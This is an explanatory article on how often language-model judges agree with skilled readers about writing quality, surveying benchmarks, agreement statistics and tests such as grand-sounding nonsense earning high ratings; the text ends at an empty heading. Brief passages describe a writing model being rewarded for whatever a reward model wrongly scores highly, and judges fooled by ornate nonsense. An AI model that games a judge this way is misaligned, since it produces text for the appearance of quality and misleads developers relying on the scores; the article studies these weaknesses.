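# How well language models judge writing, and whether they favour their own drafts

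## What is a language model asked to do when it judges writing?

A large language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next word is in a text. It writes by picking likely words one after another, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers and users also ask these models to say how good a piece of writing is, or which of two pieces is better. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. It is faster than a human reader and costs far less. Whether its verdicts can be trusted depends on how often they match those of skilled readers, and on whether it favours machine-written prose or its own writing.

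Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its name and its best-known statistic in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheap way to compare chatbots on open-ended questions. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which is of little use for such questions. Six models answered 80 two-part questions in eight categories, one of which was writing. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 people. When both judges had a clear preference, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Random choice would give 50%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random choice.

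That result is weaker evidence about judging prose than it may seem. The questions included mathematics and coding, and the human voters were mostly graduate students, not writers or editors. Many of the pairs were also easy to judge because the six models differed greatly in strength. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when two models were close in strength to nearly 100% when they were far apart. Choosing between two decent drafts is like comparing two closely matched models.

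### From the prompt to the verdict

A judge needs a prompt, which contains an instruction, the text or texts, and the form the answer should take. A short one for a pair might read:

> Below are two passages written to the same brief. Which is the better piece of writing? Ignore their length and their order. Reply with one letter, A or B.
>
> Passage A: (first text)
>
> Passage B: (second text)

The simplest way to get the verdict is to look for the letter in the model's reply. Under many prompts, including the one Zheng and colleagues used, the model is supposed to give a short explanation before the verdict and can declare a tie.

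Researchers can also measure a judge's preference from the probabilities behind its reply. Before producing its letter, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, take the probabilities of the possible verdicts and rescale them to add up to one. If "A" has probability 0.60 and "B" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the judge's preference for A is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. Unlike the letter alone, this number distinguishes a near tie from a firm choice. Many judges show position bias, meaning they favour the text in one of the two positions, so careful users run each pair in both orders.

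The same probabilities can be used to calculate perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the text. A perplexity of 10 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Familiar phrasing has lower perplexity than odd phrasing, but the same paragraph can have different perplexities for different models. Perplexity does not measure quality, since clichés and clear sentences are both easy to predict.

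### Single scores, rubrics and pairs

In the single-score format, the judge sees one text and returns a number, often from 1 to 10. This suits large collections because each text needs only one reading, but the scores are coarser than the scale suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models score 15,406 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, and between 75% and nearly all of the scores were multiples of five. The team calculated that the scale was equivalent to about 7 to 12 equally used levels, two or three times as many as a 1–5 scale gave. Two or more answers tied for the top score on 40–47% of the questions. A plain accept-or-reject verdict produced more ties, with two or more answers sharing the top result on 77–78% of questions.

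A rubric score is also a number, but the prompt spells out what the number should reflect. For example, *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a ByteDance study of creative writing, uses a rubric written for human annotators in which 3 means creative and fit to publish, 2 means competent but predictable, 1 means correct but formulaic, and 0 means fundamentally flawed or off-topic. A judge's prompt can use the same kind of wording. Sometimes a model drafts the criteria as well. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes one prompt for generating a rubric and another for scoring with it.

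In pairwise comparison, or A/B rating, the judge chooses the better of two drafts, so it doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means. The method requires many comparisons, since 20 drafts make 190 pairs, or 380 comparisons if each pair is judged in both orders.

It is less clear that comparing pairs gives better verdicts than scoring texts one at a time. When Zheng and colleagues left out ties, GPT-4 matched human voters 85% of the time in either format. When they counted ties, it matched them 66% of the time with pairs and 60% with single scores. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar small gap for a later model, GPT-4o, which was correct 90.5% of the time with pairs and 88.0% with single scores on RewardBench, a standard test of chatbot answers. Smaller models did better with single scores. None of these tests was mainly about prose, so people usually choose the format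 that suits the task, such as scores for grading or a comparison for choosing between two drafts.

### Where the verdicts go

The first large use of language models as judges was in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) describes a public leaderboard that, by June 2023, included a column of scores from GPT-4. Grading is a similar use, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading and educational feedback among the tasks that require single scores.

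In screening, a program scores a set of texts, such as job applications or story submissions, then keeps the top fraction and drops the rest. Gondara and colleagues studied the version that AI developers use, in which a judge picks the examples another model will learn from. Ties matter a great deal because the program picks at random when two texts share the top score and only one can go through.

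Developers also use judges more directly in training. They can check a model's arithmetic automatically but not its short stories, so a judge scores the stories. Often that judge is a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences to score text. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built several for *LitBench* from pairs of stories in which readers had favoured one. In the most common design, the model scores each story separately, and training adjusts it to reduce −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the preferred story's score, r₂ is the other story's score, and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. This quantity is 0.13 when the preferred story scores two points higher and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so training pushes the scores towards the readers' order. Developers can then train a second model to write text that earns high scores, but this also rewards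 the second model for producing anything the reward model wrongly scores highly.

An editing tool can use a reward model to choose among revisions without further training the model that writes them. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, generated 20 revisions of each draft and let a reward model pick one. Professional writers, without the scores, then ranked the pick, a random revision and the original draft from best to worst. The pick had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the original draft 2.26. Revision alone helped a little, but most of the gain came from the reward model's choice.

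### What counts as a right answer

Unlike an arithmetic problem, a comparison of two paragraphs has no answer key, so every study of LLM judges has to treat some human judgment as the correct answer.

The most demanding option is to require a majority of expert readers to agree. For *Beyond Correctness*, three trained annotators scored each text, and a pair was kept only if at least two of them preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it removes the close calls that a writer is most likely to need help with.

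Lay readers' judgements are cheaper to collect than experts', but the majority can prefer a different text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed pairs of short literary excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by a chatbot, to 28 readers trained in university writing programmes (MFAs) and 516 college-educated general readers. When the chatbot worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly favoured the human's writing, while the general readers leaned towards the machine's. A judge that always picked the machine's excerpt would therefore agree poorly with the trained readers but reasonably well with the general readers. Pooling the two groups would not resolve this disagreement. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds that readers fall into clusters that value different features of a story,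 which undercuts the idea that an average rating measures literary quality as such.

Lay ratings are not a reliable substitute for expert ones on plainer texts either. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two LLM judges' scores for the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries agreed with experts' scores more than the typical crowd worker's did.

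A third kind of answer key comes from editing. A professional who rewrites a paragraph presumably thinks the new version is better. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* trained its reward model on 1,000 such pairs, each a machine-written paragraph and an expert's revision of it. The method records a skilled reader's choices in detail, but it assumes that the revision succeeded.

Votes by a reading community are the most plentiful source. Fein and colleagues took stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to a shared writing prompt and vote for the stories they like. Raw vote counts are misleading because older posts have had longer to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They also dropped pairs with nearly equal votes. Longer stories had been winning about 65% of the time, so they balanced the lengths too. The remaining pairs still reflect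 the taste of one forum. In the 50 pairs they read closely, the winners often had a twist or a good joke.

Studies measure how closely a judge's verdicts match the key. For pairs, the usual measure is accuracy, the share in which the judge picks the text that the key marks as better. For scores, it is a rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Kendall's version counts the pairs that both orderings rank the same way, subtracts those they rank in opposite ways, and divides by the total number of pairs. Five drafts make ten pairs, so eight matches and two mismatches give 0.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80%. Spearman's version correlates the rank positions themselves, and a draft placed far from its correct position lowers the correlation more than a swap of two neighbours does.

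### Why human disagreement limits the score

Suppose two experts read 100 pairs of drafts and agree on 75. A judge reads the same pairs and agrees with the first expert on 55. Coin flips would match her choices on about 50 pairs, and on 55 or more roughly 18% of the time, so the judge may have no skill. If the rate held over 1,000 pairs, luck would be an unlikely explanation, but the skill would still be slight. The judge would exceed chance by 5 pairs in every 100, compared with 25 for the second expert.

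In this example, a judge can average at most 87.5 out of 100 across the two experts. It could match both experts on the 75 pairs where they agree, but on the other 25, any verdict agrees with one expert and contradicts the other. A judge that scored 75 against the first expert would agree with her as often as the second expert does.

Human agreement about prose is often lower than in this example. Researchers commonly report it as kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If each option wins about half the time, 75 matches in 100 give a kappa of 0.5. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found a kappa of 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers when they judged the quality of the excerpts by trained writers and by chatbots working from instructions alone. Those values correspond to about 70 and 54 matches in 100 under the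 same assumption. A low score against a single general reader is therefore weak evidence about the judge's ability, because another general reader would hardly do better. Agreement can be low among professionals too. A table in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives an average kappa of 0.17 for reviewers of manuscripts, across 48 studies.

This also explains how GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three voters who choose A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that sides with the majority and answers A agrees with two of the three voters. The majority choice agreed with individual voters 90% of the time on the first round of questions, so GPT-4's 85% was below the highest score possible.

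A fair test of a model judge also puts a human rater in the judge's role. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely each human rater agreed with the median of the others, and compared this with how closely the model agreed with the median of the whole panel. The ratings were of computer code and short texts describing it, not literary prose. The best model judges from three earlier studies all fell below this human baseline overall. On some of the most disputed items, a model had seemed to outperform people, but for code summaries, a human rater in the judge's role showed the same apparent advantage.

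## How often do models agree with skilled readers about which text is better?

The earliest careful test on fiction found almost no agreement beyond chance between models and skilled readers. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) took 12 short stories from *The New Yorker*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 a one-sentence summary of each plot, and had each model write a story of similar length from it. Three professionals from a group of ten judged each of the 48 stories with the author's name removed. The group consisted of writing teachers, literary agents and writers with graduate degrees in writing.

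The readers applied 14 yes-or-no tests to each story, such as whether the ending felt earned and whether the writing was free of clichés. The New Yorker stories passed 85% of these tests, Claude 1.3's stories 30%, GPT-4's 28% and GPT-3.5's 9%. When the readers ranked the four stories that shared a plot, they put the New Yorker story first 89% of the time. Differences this large should have made the task easy for a competent judge.

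The team then put the same questions to the same three models. Each model first listed the relevant parts of the story (for a question about sensory detail, everything that appealed to the five senses) and then answered yes or no. Agreement with the majority answer of the three experts, measured by kappa, averaged 0.035 for GPT-4, 0.016 for GPT-3.5 and −0.006 for Claude 1.3. GPT-4's best result was 0.31, on the question about clichés. The experts' agreement with one another averaged 0.41 per question, and their counts of how many tests a story passed correlated at 0.69.

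A kappa near zero, though, can mean that a judge answers at random or that it says yes to nearly everything. A judge of the second kind might still pick the better of two stories if it had to choose.

### The same stories as pairs, and four other sets

Chakrabarty and colleagues gave newer models that choice in the Writing Quality Benchmark, published with *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* in April 2025. It contains 4,729 pairs from five older datasets, including 144 pairs made from the stories in *Art or Artifice?*. On those 144 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) agreed with the experts 56% of the time, its o1 (December 2024) 67%, and its o3 (April 2025) 85%. The newer models may have done better partly because they had trained on the New Yorker stories, which were already in print.

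The other four sets were harder. The table shows each judge's accuracy in percent, where random guessing would score 50. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese open model from January 2025.

| Set | Pairs | What the judge compares | Whose preference counts | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art or Artifice | 144 | New Yorker and machine-written stories | Experts | 56.2 | 54.9 | 67.4 | 85.4 |
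| Style Mimic | 300 | An award-winning author and a writing student's imitation | Experts | 47.7 | 47.3 | 68.7 | 67.5 |
| LAMP | 1,206 | Machine-written paragraphs and professionals' edits of them | Experts | 37.8 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 41.4 |
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | A human text and a machine-written one | Experts | 7.5 | 31.5 | 25.8 | 67.7 |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two chatbots' answers | Crowd | 55.4 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
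| Mean of the five | | | | 40.9 | 46.0 | 51.7 | 64.3 |

The common claim that leading models judge writing no better than chance comes from the bottom row. That row is a plain average, so one extreme set can move it a long way. On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o chose the machine's text more than nine times in ten. A commercial detector of machine-written text scored 100% on the same set, so the experts must have chosen the human text in essentially every pair. The set therefore mainly measures whether a judge prefers human or machine prose. Without it, GPT-4o averages 49% and DeepSeek-R1 50%, which still look like chance, but o1 averages 58% and o3 63%, which shows some skill.

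Style Mimic avoids the problem because people wrote both texts. Its experts agreed with o1 and o3 about two-thirds of the time, which is respectable when the choice is between an established author and a trained imitator. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than chance.

The LAMP results are the most worrying for anyone who wants a model to compare drafts. The two versions in each pair differ by the kind of changes an editor makes, about eight in a passage of a few hundred words. All four judges scored between 38% and 41% on 1,206 pairs, which is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be chance. Scores would be this low if the judges tended to prefer the original machine prose to the professional's revision. Moving from o1 to o3 made almost no difference here, although it helped a lot on the New Yorker stories.

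### Pairs with the obvious errors removed

A judge can get many comparisons right just by noticing mistakes. *Beyond Correctness*, by a ByteDance team, introduced WritingPreferenceBench in October 2025 to prevent this. Two writing instructors drafted short briefs for 51 kinds of writing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts. Twenty models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter dropped about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors, contradicted the facts or ignored the prompt.

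The annotators who scored the remaining texts had passed a test of their critical writing and taken eight hours of training. After discarding pairs with a large difference in length, the team kept 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, all written by models. Of the two conditions described earlier, the one-point gap must have excluded more pairs than the requirement that two of the three annotators agree, because at least two will always agree when all three have a preference. In English, the median preferred text scored 3 (fit to publish) and the median rejected text scored 2 (competent but predictable).

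Fourteen general-purpose models, nearly all from 2025, judged the pairs. Their average accuracy across the two languages was 53.9%, which the paper calls indistinguishable from chance, but individual judges varied widely. On the English pairs, ByteDance's own Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and Claude 4 Opus 61.0%. A judge guessing at random would rarely score above 53% on 1,200 pairs, so all three had real if modest skill. At the low end, o3 scored 48.1%, although it had done best among the ordinary LLM judges on the Writing Quality Benchmark six months earlier, so doing well on one test of taste does not guarantee doing well on another.

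Seven reward models averaged 58.2%. The best of them, a small model called RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B that writes out its reasoning before it scores, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% as the score for reward models of this type in general, but the other two tested scored 57% and 63% in English. The average for all seven is not very informative, because one was built for mathematics and the English results for two unrelated models are identical in all but one figure, which looks like a copying error. The 81.8% score does mean that something in the texts predicts the annotators' choices, so random disagreement among the annotators cannot fully explain the other judges' low scores.

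Accuracy also varied by genre. Averaged over the 14 general-purpose judges, English accuracy was 62% for functional documents such as abstracts and cover letters, 53% for fiction and 49% for humour. In Chinese, the order was reversed, with 66% for fiction and 46% for functional documents. Different annotators scored the two languages, so the pattern may reflect their tastes as much as the genres.

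The largest differences between genres rest on very few texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on English poetry and 35% on English scripts, and o3 scored 72% and 22%. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 25 pairs of poems and 23 pairs of scripts. Random guessing on 23 pairs would usually score between 30% and 70%. Still, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the scripts. They all judged the same pairs, and most seem to have favoured something in those scripts that the annotators did not.

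### Scores for creativity

Some studies have people and a model rate separate qualities of a text, then check whether their scores correlate. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) did this with 100 stories from the Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and one LLM judge rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. On the human-written stories, Kendall's correlation between the judge's ratings and people's was 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail), 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

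The study came out in August 2026, but its judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in December 2024. The authors chose it for its cost and openness, and say that other models might behave differently. The judge's scores were also so close together that they were hardly any use for ranking the stories. It gave the human-written stories an average of 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, where people gave 3.16, and it gave every machine-written story a 5.

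The human ratings were also an imprecise standard. The 115 raters ranged from professors to people with no academic background, and each story received only about two ratings, so its average depended heavily on who read it. That would limit the correlation for any judge. The near-zero figure for surprise is good evidence against using this model to score stories, but weak evidence about LLM judges in general, and it does not show how closely any of them match professional writers.

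*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) reports a more favourable result for very short texts. Two annotators scored 200 Persian literary texts, half by ordinary Persian speakers and half by GPT-3.5, by answering 12 questions covering originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration. The human texts came from a collection whose entries average about 26 words. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

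On the human-written texts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, came about as close to the annotators as they came to each other:

| Quality | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the annotators' average | The two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Flexibility | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Elaboration | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The comparison slightly favours Claude, because the average of two people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. On the texts by GPT-3.5, Claude's agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.69 and the annotators' from 0.69 to 0.78. GPT-4o did about as well as Claude on most qualities, but its agreement on the fluency of human-written texts was −0.26, meaning that it tended to give lower ratings to the texts the annotators rated higher.

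The same group then ran a larger test, with less encouraging results. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, used 200 texts from the same dataset, five annotators, and seven models from 2025 as judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On human-written texts, the average Spearman correlation with the annotators was 0.40 for originality, 0.35 for elaboration, 0.34 for creativity, 0.30 for fluency and 0.20 for emotion. It was 0.07 for attractiveness, meaning how appealing and engaging the text was. Of these qualities, attractiveness is the closest to what most people mean when they ask which of two texts is better, although readers may also differ most on it.

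Even the better correlations may not require much literary judgement. Modarres and colleagues counted the distinct words in each text, leaving out common ones such as "and", and found that this count correlated at 0.67 with people's scores for elaboration. On the human-written texts, the count correlated more closely with people's scores than did the scores from Claude, the strongest judge overall. A model that measured only how much a text contained would therefore do well on elaboration.

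The judges were also inconsistent, which limits how closely they can agree with skilled readers. When the researchers paraphrased the question about fluency, Claude's new scores correlated at only 0.33 with its old ones for the same texts. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge gave consistent verdicts over three runs only 40% of the time, even when the wording stayed the same.

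Averages over many texts can hide this instability. Lu and colleagues compared 150 film plots by people with 150 by language models, and treated the human plots as more creative. The judge gave the human plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and the machine-written ones 2.02. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random human plot would outscore a random machine-written one about three times in four. People agreed with the creativity labels at a similar rate (73%) in a check of random pairs. The judge could therefore separate the two groups fairly well while remaining unreliable about any single plot. It could not separate the introductions of research papers accepted by a machine-learning conference from those of rejected papers, which averaged 2.84 and 2.85 respectively.

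### Stories that a crowd has voted on

The strongest evidence for ordinary LLM judges comes from LitBench, a benchmark by Fein and colleagues with 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories posted since January 2023. In each pair, the story with clearly more votes counts as the better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked it 73% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 71%, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini 70%. Smaller models did worse, down to 58% for Llama 3.1 8B. The best judges trained on similar votes reached 78%, so the leading general-purpose models of early 2025 were only five to eight points behind.

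To help the judges do well, the team wrote several prompts, tried them on 500 other pairs and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. Some of these prompts asked which story would get more votes on Reddit, and listed what Reddit users tend to like. Predicting votes is different from deciding which story is better, and a model may be good at it without sharing a professional editor's taste. Some of the judges may also have been trained on the stories or on discussions of them, since the posts date from 2023 onwards and several of the models are from 2025.

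The result did not carry over to new machine-written stories. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, used one of their trained judges to pick the best and worst, and showed these to crowd workers. The workers chose the trained judge's favourite 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the workers about as often as chance would predict. But the workers were split fairly evenly between the two stories, so even an excellent judge could not have matched individual workers very often.

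### Why the results are so far apart

The spread in scores comes from differences between the tests as well as between the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on one set of stories and 50% on another, and o3 ranged from 85% on the New Yorker pairs to 41% on the edited paragraphs.

One difference is the gap in quality between the texts. The New Yorker stories were so much better than the early machine-written ones that the experts had little trouble ranking them, and Fein and colleagues discarded pairs in which the two texts had similar numbers of votes. The edited paragraphs in LAMP and the machine-written stories were closer in quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the effect with their own trained judge. An individual expert preferred the text the judge scored higher only 55% of the time when the scores were less than half a point apart on its ten-point scale, but 80% of the time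 when they were more than three points apart. A judge's measured agreement with experts therefore depends heavily on which pairs a researcher picks.

Agreement also depends on whose preferences the models are compared with. A large difference in votes averages the reactions of many readers, so it reflects much less individual variation than the judgments of two or three annotators. Votes also favour popular features, which in LitBench often meant a twist or a joke, and a model can learn from the internet that such stories do well. An expert's preference for a restrained revision over a showier draft is harder to learn this way. This could explain why strong models do much better on votes than on professional edits. No study has settled the question by giving the same pairs to both kinds of reader and then to the models.

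Expert judgment is a firmer standard for some kinds of writing than for others. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* measures agreement between raters on a scale that reads like kappa. Seven joke writers who rated 80 short jokes reached 0.40. Seven people who rated the quality of arguments reached at most 0.22, and the two who agreed most reached only 0.35 to 0.39.

Agreement also depends on what the judge has to assess. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) suggests that models may share some of people's standards but not others, which would produce close agreement on some tasks and systematic disagreement on others. The Persian results fit this, with moderate correlations for originality and elaboration and almost none for attractiveness. The results for summaries, where the criteria are more concrete than in fiction, fit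 it too.

### Judges released in 2026

Most of the numbers so far describe models from 2024 and 2025. Tests of newer judges mostly cover other kinds of writing, and their results are mixed.

The most recent study, from November 2026, is *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, the study of summaries mentioned earlier. Its two judges, one of them Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, agreed with experts more than crowd workers did on three of four qualities. On the fourth, fluency, both groups' agreement with the experts was below zero. The judges gave much lower marks for fluency than the experts did, which is odd because fluency might seem the easiest of the four for a language model to recognise.

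Newer models are not obviously better than older ones at judging academic prose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) removed one section from each of a set of strong research papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. When the same two models judged the sections, they preferred the machine-written ones to the originals, both in direct comparisons and with rubrics that a model had drafted. This test assumes that the published section is better, which is reasonable for carefully chosen papers but is no substitute for a blind comparison by experts.

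Judges of the same generation can also disagree. *TIDES* (2026) compared conversations written by an ordinary model with conversations written by versions of it that had extra training on real group discussions. Human raters preferred the ordinary model. In comparisons with one of the retrained versions, GPT-5.4 also preferred the ordinary model, choosing it 72.5% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 slightly favoured the retrained version, choosing the ordinary model only 45% of the time.

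Agreement between two models may not mean that their verdict is reliable. *LitReview Arena* (2026) had experts and LLM judges compare literature reviews written by AI systems. Two judges from 2025, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, even those on which they matched the experts poorly. The experts were not simply divided, since they agreed with one another 86% of the time on a review's overall usefulness. The researchers suspect that both models gave too much weight to smooth, well-formatted prose and too little to whether the cited papers supported the claims. If so, a second model would often repeat the first one's mistake, so their agreement would make the verdict look more reliable than it is.

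## Which features of a text sway a model's verdict?

When a model's verdict differs from that of experts, its scores alone don't show why, because two texts usually differ in many ways. The higher score may be due to smooth prose, neat formatting or some other strength. A researcher can narrow down the cause by changing one feature of a text and having the model score it again.

### Nonsense that sounds literary

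*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 report by the news agency AFP in The Star, describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT models consistently rated nonsense above plain prose. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, started with a scene of three short sentences, in which a man walks along a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The models rated the literary quality of each version out of 10, and he repeated the tests many times.

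GPT gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". The words are grand (Götterdämmerung is the twilight of the gods, and the eschaton is the end of the world), but they describe nothing a reader could picture. The milder versions might deserve a higher score than the original scene, which has little atmosphere, but a high score is much harder to defend for a sentence with no discernible meaning.

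Newer models did not solve the problem. Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, and his later tests ran from GPT-5, released that month, to GPT-5.4. The models still gave high ratings when set to reason in writing before answering. After August, GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them, but he had published the phrases, so the model could also have learned them from ordinary training data. A test phrase becomes less useful once it is public, because a model can learn to recognise it and still have the weakness.

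Heilig also found the effect outside fiction. When he added nonsense to an argument, GPT's evaluation of it could go up or down. He also found that the effect could pass from one version of a model to the next when models judge each other's work. This is a risk for any developer who trains a model on a judge's scores.

The Star gives no scores, so it is hard to tell by how much the nonsense beat the plain scene, or whether jargon mattered more than atmosphere. The tests covered only one company's models and very short texts, and they do not show why the models preferred the nonsense. The models may associate certain words with writing that critics praise, and give credit for those words even when the sentence fails. A preference for predictable, low-perplexity text is a less likely explanation, because the nonsense is presumably hard to predict.

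Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, accepted that nonsense can "short circuit" a model's judgement but doubted that people's judgement is very different. He expects blind spots in almost any form of intelligence.

Testing Heilig's comparison would require showing people the same phrases, but a study of Czech poetry offers some indirect evidence. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), readers rated how much sense poems made. Modern poems by people averaged 1.61 and nonsense poems by people 1.71, a difference small enough to be chance. Readers may therefore be used to serious poetry that they cannot follow, and some might give Heilig's phrases the benefit of the doubt. But the readers did distinguish between the two kinds of poem, rating the nonsense as less serious. The ratings of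 sense also do not show whether readers thought the poems were good.

Even if people do share the weakness, it may do more harm in a model. Members of a panel can catch errors that others miss, but every copy of the same model is likely to make the same mistake. Shevlin himself warned that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation", citing academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

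### What happens when good prose is damaged

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) worked in the opposite direction, making admired prose worse. He first had DeepSeek-R1 sort 30 texts into the six tiers they came from (literary fiction, prestige journalism, news, blogs, social media and anonymous forums such as 4chan) and score each from 1 to 10. The model placed 24 correctly and averaged 79% over five further runs, where guessing would give about 17%.

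That accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the tiers are also genres. A 4chan post has a distinctive format, so a model can place it in the bottom tier without judging its quality. The scores for news are more informative. The news texts were the hardest to read by a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables, with a US school grade level of 12.2, compared with 7.2 for the literary fiction. Yet news received about 6 out of 10 and literary fiction mostly 9 or 10. So the model was not just rewarding long words and sentences, though it might have scored news lower because of its genre.

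The second experiment avoids the problem of genre by comparing each passage with damaged versions of itself. Moëll took passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*. He wrote six damaged versions of each by hand. DeepSeek-R1 scored all the versions in five separate runs, and a second reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ, scored them once. The table shows the average points lost.

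| Damage | What Moëll changed | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Common synonyms for sophisticated words, such as "mean" for "spiteful" | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | No metaphors or sensory details | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | Neutral prose without the author's personality | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure | Simpler sentences and broken-up prose | 2.78 | 3.20 |
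| Combined | All of the above | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Plainer words and missing metaphors counted against a text least with both models. Changes to the way the sentences fit together and to the author's manner counted against it more. These are closer to what a writing teacher would mean by craft, which suggests that the judges respond to more than surface decoration.

The result doesn't show that the models judge the deeper qualities of a story, though, because none of the changes targeted the plot, the characters or the ideas. "Structure" here means sentence structure, which is still a surface feature. The changes to rhythm and structure also overlap, since both break long sentences into shorter ones, so a model that only penalised choppy prose would lower its score for both.

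With only five passages, a single author can change an average a lot. Simplifying the structure lowered Fitzgerald's score by 6.2 points, and without him the average loss falls from 2.8 to about 1.9. Neutral prose lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points but Orwell's by only 0.4, and without Woolf the average loss falls from 2.3 to about 1.5. DeepSeek-R1 scored the same passages consistently across five runs, but other passages might give different results. In QwQ's single run, neutral prose alone lowered scores more than all the damage at once, perhaps partly because a failed connection left Fitzgerald out of the average for voice. The steadiest finding is that simpler vocabulary lowered scores only slightly, which held for every author and both models.

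People did not score the damaged versions, so the experiment shows what moves these two models' scores but not whether those scores are wrong. A skilled reader might, like the models, forgive plainer words more easily than broken sentences, in which case the models would be behaving sensibly.

These results seem to conflict with Heilig's. In his experiment, grand words raised the scores of a plain scene, but here removing sophisticated words from good prose hardly lowered its scores. The two experiments used different models, which could fully explain the difference. A judge may also rely on ornate words mainly when a text has few other signs of a skilled author, such as well-made sentences. Heilig's rewriting also changed more than individual words, since his most extreme phrases have the clipped syntax of experimental prose. Settling the matter would require making both kinds of change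 to the same texts and having the same model score them.

### Famous passages

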